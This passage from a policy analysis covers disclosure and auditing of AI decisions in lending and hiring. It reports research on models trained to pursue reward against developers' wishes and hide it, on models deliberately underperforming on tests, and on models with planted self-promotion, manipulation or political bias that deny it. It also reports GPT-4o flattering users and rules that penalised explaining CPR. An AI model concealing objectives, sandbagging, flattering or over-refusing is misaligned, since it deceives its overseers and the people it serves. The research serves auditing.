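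The suit still matters because a court order from April 27 also covers the replacement. The order, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), bars the attorney general from enforcing either act for violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's next request for an injunction. Davis Wright Tremaine gives June 11 as the deadline for that request, but Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that xAI has 28 days from a step by the attorney general. If that step was adopting final rules on November 19, xAI has until December 17. Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) reported in October that enforcement was still on hold. Colorado's notices may therefore become compulsory on January 1 before anyone can enforce them.

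An important ruling is pending in xAI's other case, against AB 2013. Judge Jesus Bernal treated the training-data summaries as commercial speech because they help people compare products, but he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the most lenient test. He refused to block the law but saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18, 2026, and had not ruled ten days later.

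Another Ninth Circuit ruling from that month gives a hint. The court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk (Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*). The blocked reports involve more estimates and opinions than the permitted ones, which cover things a company can measure.

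### The safest wording and its cost

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments, to tie them to a product or service, and not to make companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. For the applicant at 12%, a notice on those lines would read:

> Our model estimates a 12% chance that you will miss three monthly payments within a year. We approve applicants whose estimate is below 9.1%.

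Both sentences describe the lender's own product in a letter about a transaction, and the lender can't reasonably call either one controversial. They are also short, which helps under the middle test. The rule should specify these facts and let the lender add an explanation on a separate page. New York's sentence has survived so far, but it says only that an algorithm was involved, and that kind of label made practically no difference in the chatbot experiment.

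This wording mainly leaves out the lender's goal, so the applicant no longer learns that the lender ignored future business or that a lender with a different goal might approve them. The wording could still include "Did we count business you might bring us later? No", because that is a fact about the lender's method. "Another lender may accept a higher risk" is harder to defend, because it makes the lender predict what its rivals will do and send them a customer. A regulator could publish that advice on its own website, since the First Amendment doesn't stop the government from speaking for itself.

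The wording also leaves out whether missed payments are a good measure of creditworthiness, and why the lender chose them. A drafter might want the lender to answer those questions confidentially to a regulator, but that would not fully resolve the compelled-speech problem. The Ninth Circuit has also blocked a California law that made online services write reports on the risks their products posed to children, because it required companies to give opinions. Asking for documents the lender already has, such as the minutes of the meeting where it chose the target, would be safer than making it write a new assessment of whether the choice was fair.

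States can demand more disclosure from their own public bodies than from private companies, because public bodies have no First Amendment right to refuse. Pennsylvania could require Allegheny County to explain in every notice why it uses court-ordered removal as a proxy for harm and what that proxy might miss.

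## Checking that the stated objective is the real one

A deployer that has to state its system's objective can still give people the wrong idea of it. The notice may be true but misleading, or it may leave out a rule that the system follows. Training may also have produced behavior that nobody at the company intended, which is a particular problem with language models.

### Wording that reassures

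An explanation can make people trust a system more even when it contains nothing useful. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) summarizes several experiments on these explanations, which researchers call "placebic". In one, empty explanations changed people's trust in a system that recommended healthy choices as much as real explanations did. In another, they raised trust only when people thought the explanation came from a human. A manager's signature on a refusal letter might therefore make people trust an empty explanation more, even if software wrote the letter.

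In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), people used data about a case to judge the size of a model's error. Some also read an explanation that a language model had written for that case, and others read one it had written for a different case. They were right 48% of the time with the matching explanation, 46% with the mismatched one and 45% with no explanation, and these differences could easily be chance. The matching explanations still made people more confident. The mismatched ones seemed to as well, though the evidence for that is borderline.

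*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), however, found that adding an explanation never raised people's reported trust and lowered their trust in the most accurate system. People also distrusted a very inaccurate system whatever explanation came with it. But participants saw many of its predictions, whereas a loan applicant sees one decision and usually can't tell whether it is a mistake.

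Explanations that leave out the awkward parts may be more dangerous than empty ones. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built a model that used race and gender, among other facts, to judge who was too risky to release on bail. They then used software to generate a simplified account that matched the model's decisions as closely as possible while leaving out race and gender and including facts that people expect to matter, such as earlier jail terms and missed court dates. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model after seeing this account as after seeing the model's real rules.

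A false statement of a system's objective can fit all of its decisions because people's characteristics can be correlated. Suppose a lender refuses everyone from one neighborhood, and its residents are the only applicants with short credit histories. The statement "we refuse people with short credit histories" would then match every decision the lender made. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can match a model perfectly and still mislead people about what the model uses.

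In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) present software that automatically searches many short lists of rules that imitate an unfair model and picks out those that look fair. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) cites research showing that companies could also manipulate versions of two popular explanation tools to understate a model's unfairness. One of these tools, SHAP, is based on Shapley values, which some lenders could use to choose the reasons they give.

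These studies show that the method works, but not that lenders use it. They also concern the factors in a decision, and a deployer can be just as selective about its objective. A lender whose model predicts default and whose cutoff maximizes profit can truthfully write "we assess whether you can afford the loan" and say nothing more. A rule that specifies which facts the lender must state leaves less room for such omissions, but someone still has to check that the lender states those facts correctly.

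### Testing the cutoff against decisions

Suppose a lender's notices give its cutoff as a 9.1% chance of default, but an auditor finds that it refused 60 of the 400 applicants whose estimated chance was 7%. The notices are then wrong or incomplete, though the lender may not have lied. A loan officer may have overruled the model. The lender may automatically refuse anyone who has been bankrupt, or it may have tightened its cutoff in April and forgotten to update the notices. It may also consider something the notices leave out, such as what else it could do with the money. In a month when it could earn more than $69 by using the same money elsewhere, its best cutoff would fall below 7%.

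The pattern of refusals usually narrows down the possible explanations. If all 60 date from April or later, the lender probably changed its cutoff. If all 60 applicants had been bankrupt, the lender has a second rule, which the notice should have mentioned.

To see such patterns, the auditor needs a record of each application with its date, the model's estimate, the cutoff in force, the decision and any change that staff made. A sample is enough as long as the auditor chooses it, because a company that picks the sample can leave out the embarrassing cases. Other statements in the notice need different evidence:

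| What the lender states | How an auditor can test it | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| "We approve applicants below 9.1%" | Look for refusals below the cutoff and approvals above it | Records of individual decisions |
| "We estimate your chance of missing three payments within a year" | Check which outcome the developer trained the model on, then compare estimates with what borrowers did | Training data and at least a year of payment records |
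| "We do not count future business" | Change only the facts that suggest future business and run the application again | Permission to run test cases through the whole system |
| "We set the limit by comparing gains and losses on this loan" | Recalculate the limit | Profit and loss figures, and records of how staff chose the limit |

The target variable is the easiest thing for an auditor with inside access to check, because the outcome the model learned to predict is a column in its training data. Payment records show whether the model's estimates are accurate. Of 1,000 borrowers to whom the model gave a 7% chance of default, about 70 should default, and chance would rarely produce fewer than 54 or more than 86. If 120 defaulted, the model would be inaccurate or would be estimating something else. The auditor can't run this check on people the lender refused, because nobody knows whether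 they would have repaid. The lender could approve a small random sample of them to find out, but it would lose money on some of those loans.

The deployer's goal is the hardest to check. An auditor can compare the profit from borderline applicants in different groups, as Dobbie and colleagues did to show that the UK lender's examiners were not choosing applicants for long-run profit. But it is easier to rule out a goal from a lender's decisions than to identify one, because lenders with different goals can arrive at the same 18.9% cutoff. To find out why the lender chose that figure, an auditor has to read its internal documents and interview its staff.

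Nobody could audit every deployer this thoroughly. Cofone and Strandburg would use a system's error profile to decide which deployers to examine. If a system makes far more mistakes about one group, or far more of one kind of mistake, they would presume that its designers may be serving their own interests and would make the deployer justify the pattern or disclose more. They treat the pattern as a reason to investigate, not as proof of discrimination, so a regulator can act on it without first settling which definition of fairness is right.

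Outsiders can also do some checking if the notice is specific, whereas a vague notice gives them too little detail to find a contradiction. A letter that gives a 7% estimate, a 9.1% cutoff and a refusal contradicts itself, and the applicant could take it straight to the regulator. Dun & Bradstreet's explanation to CK similarly contradicted the profile behind her refusal.

### Reasons that a language model leaves out

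The reasoning a language model writes before giving an answer may leave out factors that affect its decision. An employer who reads the reasoning behind a few dozen scores, and sees only sales experience and clear writing mentioned, might therefore be wrong to conclude that the model is following the notice. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this risk by looking for factors that changed a model's decisions but seldom appeared in its reasoning.

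One way to check is to make two versions of each application that differ in one respect, then count how often the decision changes. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 acted as a loan officer on 2,500 invented applications. Adding a sentence that gave the applicant a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points, or about 90 loans. Where the decision changed, only 12.4% of the model's responses cited religion as a factor. In one pair with identical finances, the model treated the applicant's debts as a decisive problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

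Arcuschin and colleagues ran similar tests on seven models making loan, hiring and university admissions decisions. In hiring, several models favored women or people whose names suggested they were Black, and one favored Spanish speakers. The effects were mostly between three and five percentage points. The models date from 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

An auditor can use the same method without seeing inside the model. The auditor needs a few thousand test applications, the deployer's exact instructions and the same version of the model. Another language model can suggest which factors to test, so the auditor doesn't have to guess them all. To check the employer's instruction to subtract two points for a long gap in employment, the auditor would add such a gap to several hundred applications and measure how far the scores fell. If the average drop were half a point or four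 points, the notice would quote the instructions accurately but misdescribe the decisions.

Reading a model's reasoning may become even less useful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey, who works on understanding the internals of Anthropic's models, adds that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

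### Why the training objective doesn't settle what a model does

Different behaviors can earn a model the same reward in training. If human raters give high scores to answers that seem correct, for example, a model could earn those scores by being right or by sounding confident. The raters can't tell the difference on questions they can't check, so the developer may not know which behavior the model has learned until people use it for something new.

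In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made the model more prone to flattering its users, even though OpenAI had instructed it not to in its published specification. According to *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI blamed the way it had weighted different feedback signals. Anyone who had read the specification to find out how the model behaved would have been misled, although OpenAI presumably meant what it had written.

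Scoring models can also behave differently from what their designers intended. Cofone and Strandburg cite a résumé-screening tool that Amazon developed, which was supposed to be more neutral than human recruiters but systematically disadvantaged women. An auditor can at least look up a scoring model's target variable to see what it learned to predict, whereas a language model that has gone through several kinds of training has no single target variable.

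### Audits for hidden objectives

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether auditors could discover an objective that a model's developers had hidden. Its researchers trained a language model to pursue high scores from its reward signal, even in ways its developers would not have wanted, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. The paper also mentions a different experiment, in which auditors who could only exchange messages with the models failed to identify those that were deliberately doing badly on tests.

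One model is too few to show how well auditing works in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with hidden behaviors. Some of the models subtly promoted themselves, some tried to make users emotionally attached to them, and some favored Russia's interests when discussing policy. Most had learned not to admit the behavior when asked. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. The researchers counted the audit as a success if any guess was right.

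The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts with ordinary chat alone. The best additional tool, which had a second AI system write many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58%. The average success rate across all the tools was 22.2% on the models that were hardest to audit.

Suppose a regulator thinks one model in ten has a hidden behavior of this kind. If an audit would find it 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean result should lower the regulator's estimate from 10% to about 4.5%. If the audit would find it only 22% of the time, the estimate should fall to about 8%. A deployer that advertises a clean audit should therefore have to disclose how often the same method finds problems that researchers planted.

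The figures could be too low or too high for real audits. The investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one with more time would probably do better. But the researchers had planted each behavior, and Sheshadri and colleagues say planted behaviors may be easier to find than ones that emerge gradually in ordinary training.

### Whether models follow published specifications

Several studies have tested whether models follow the specifications their developers publish. Ahmed and colleagues wrote 20 test questions for each of more than 100 statements in developers' published rules. They then had each developer's model judge whether the answers complied, reasoning that a company's model should at least satisfy the company's own judge. Anthropic's models complied about 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. The Google figure is the least reliable because it is based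 on rules for an older system, Sparrow, and Chan notes in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that it is unclear whether those rules still apply to Google's models.

OpenAI has since published its own test, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). It has 596 questions covering the parts of the specification that deal with text. GPT-4o complied on 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. These figures are not comparable with those from Ahmed and colleagues, because the questions and the marking differ. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the totals too seriously, because every question counts equally, however important it is. Most of the questions describe simple everyday situations, and none is designed to trick the model.

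Some of the failures come from the specification itself. Ahmed and colleagues found that the judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR in an emergency, because OpenAI's rules called for generic advice and a disclaimer. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that set one value against another. In one, a user wants to promise a company's board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will save 50% on IT costs. A model can't help with this as asked and also give the board an accurate picture.

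Zhang and colleagues compared five OpenAI models that were all supposed to follow the same specification. On the requests where the models differed most, three AI judges found fault with all five in 5.1% of cases, against 1.1% for randomly chosen requests. Many of those cases involved rules that contradicted each other or allowed more than one reading. The judges agreed only about 70% of the time, even though they read the same specification. If the judges can't agree on what a rule requires, a regulator would struggle to prove that a company had broken it.

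Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training, which is meant to give a model the values and behavior its developer intends, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape the character of Anthropic's Claude often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. A model that treats people fairly in the conversations its developer tested might therefore treat them unfairly when it ranks warehouse workers by their shift records.

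None of these studies tested hiring or lending, so a rejected applicant can learn very little from a developer's compliance figure. Chan suggests that companies that build on a model could publish their own specifications, with evidence that the model follows them. These might be more useful than the developer's, Chan adds. An employer would publish its criteria and the results of paired tests. It could then state in the notice what the system does: "We told the model to subtract two points for a gap of more than a year. In our tests it subtracted 1.8 on average."

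### Penalties for a false notice

A state can punish a false notice more easily than it can require a true one, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. The Federal Trade Commission Act already bans deceptive business practices. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, and the commission doesn't have to prove intent to mislead. Other regulators enforce similar bans against banks, and states have their own laws.

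These laws work better on specific notices than on vague ones. "We approve only applicants below 9.1%" is either true or false, whereas a court would probably dismiss "we lend responsibly" as ordinary promotional language, so a deployer worried about penalties will prefer vague notices. Chan expects a similar problem with specifications, because a developer that has to prove its models comply may leave out rules that its models have trouble following. This is another reason for a disclosure rule to list the exact facts a notice must contain.

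General deception law has other gaps. A lender could argue that it wasn't selling anything when it sent a refusal letter, so the applicant made no choice based on it. The applicant could reply that the letter affected where they applied next, but it's unclear who would win. Job applicants may not count as consumers, and these laws mostly don't cover public bodies such as Allegheny County. Individuals can't sue under the federal act. It would be safer for the disclosure rule itself to prohibit false and misleading notices, whoever sends them.

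To check a deployer's notice, a regulator needs something to compare it with. Under the EU AI Act, authorities will be able to use the developer's technical file, which must state what the system is designed to optimize for. Other jurisdictions could let regulators demand the same kind of file without first showing that the notice is false, since regulators would often need the file to show that.

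Chan notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models has developers submit their specifications to the European Commission's AI Office. Developers may also have to document whether their models follow them, but only where the behavior relates to a large-scale risk, such as harmful manipulation. This requirement probably wouldn't cover how a model scores job applications.

### Keeping records and updating the notice

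An auditor needs to test each notice against the version of the system it describes, which may no longer be in use. For each decision, the deployer should keep the date, the model version, the estimate or score, the cutoff or instructions in force, any change staff made, and the notice it sent. It should also keep a working copy of each old version, or have the developer keep one, because many of the tests require running the system again.

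Existing rules require only part of this. US lenders must generally keep consumers' applications, and the information they used to evaluate them, for 25 months after giving their decision. This rule doesn't clearly cover the cutoff or a retired model. The EU AI Act will require developers to keep the technical file for ten years, but a system's automatic logs must be kept for at least six months. Someone who was refused a job in January and complained in September might find that the record of their case no longer existed, even though the technical file did.

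The deployer should change the notice on the day it changes the target variable, the stated goal or the instructions, or moves the cutoff outside the published range. Language models need an extra safeguard because a developer can update the model while the employer's instructions stay the same. The employer could keep 300 old applications as a fixed test set and rescore them after every update. If many scores changed, it would have to repeat its paired tests and correct the notice.

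Someone may also change the instructions without permission. Chan writes that an unauthorized change to the instructions for xAI's chatbot, Grok, led it to make frequent antisemitic comments in July 2025. The chips that run the model could produce a signed record that lets outsiders verify that the instructions in use match the published ones. This might slow the system down, and Chan presents it as something developers could commit to in future. A simpler precaution is to log every change and require a second employee to approve it.

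A deployer that finds its notice was wrong should contact the people affected as well as correct future letters. Suppose the lender discovers that its software used a cutoff of 6.5% for two months while its letters gave 9.1%. It should write to everyone it refused whose estimate fell between those figures and offer to reconsider their applications. A rule could reduce the penalty for deployers that do this promptly, since otherwise a lender that found the mistake would have a good reason to keep quiet about it.
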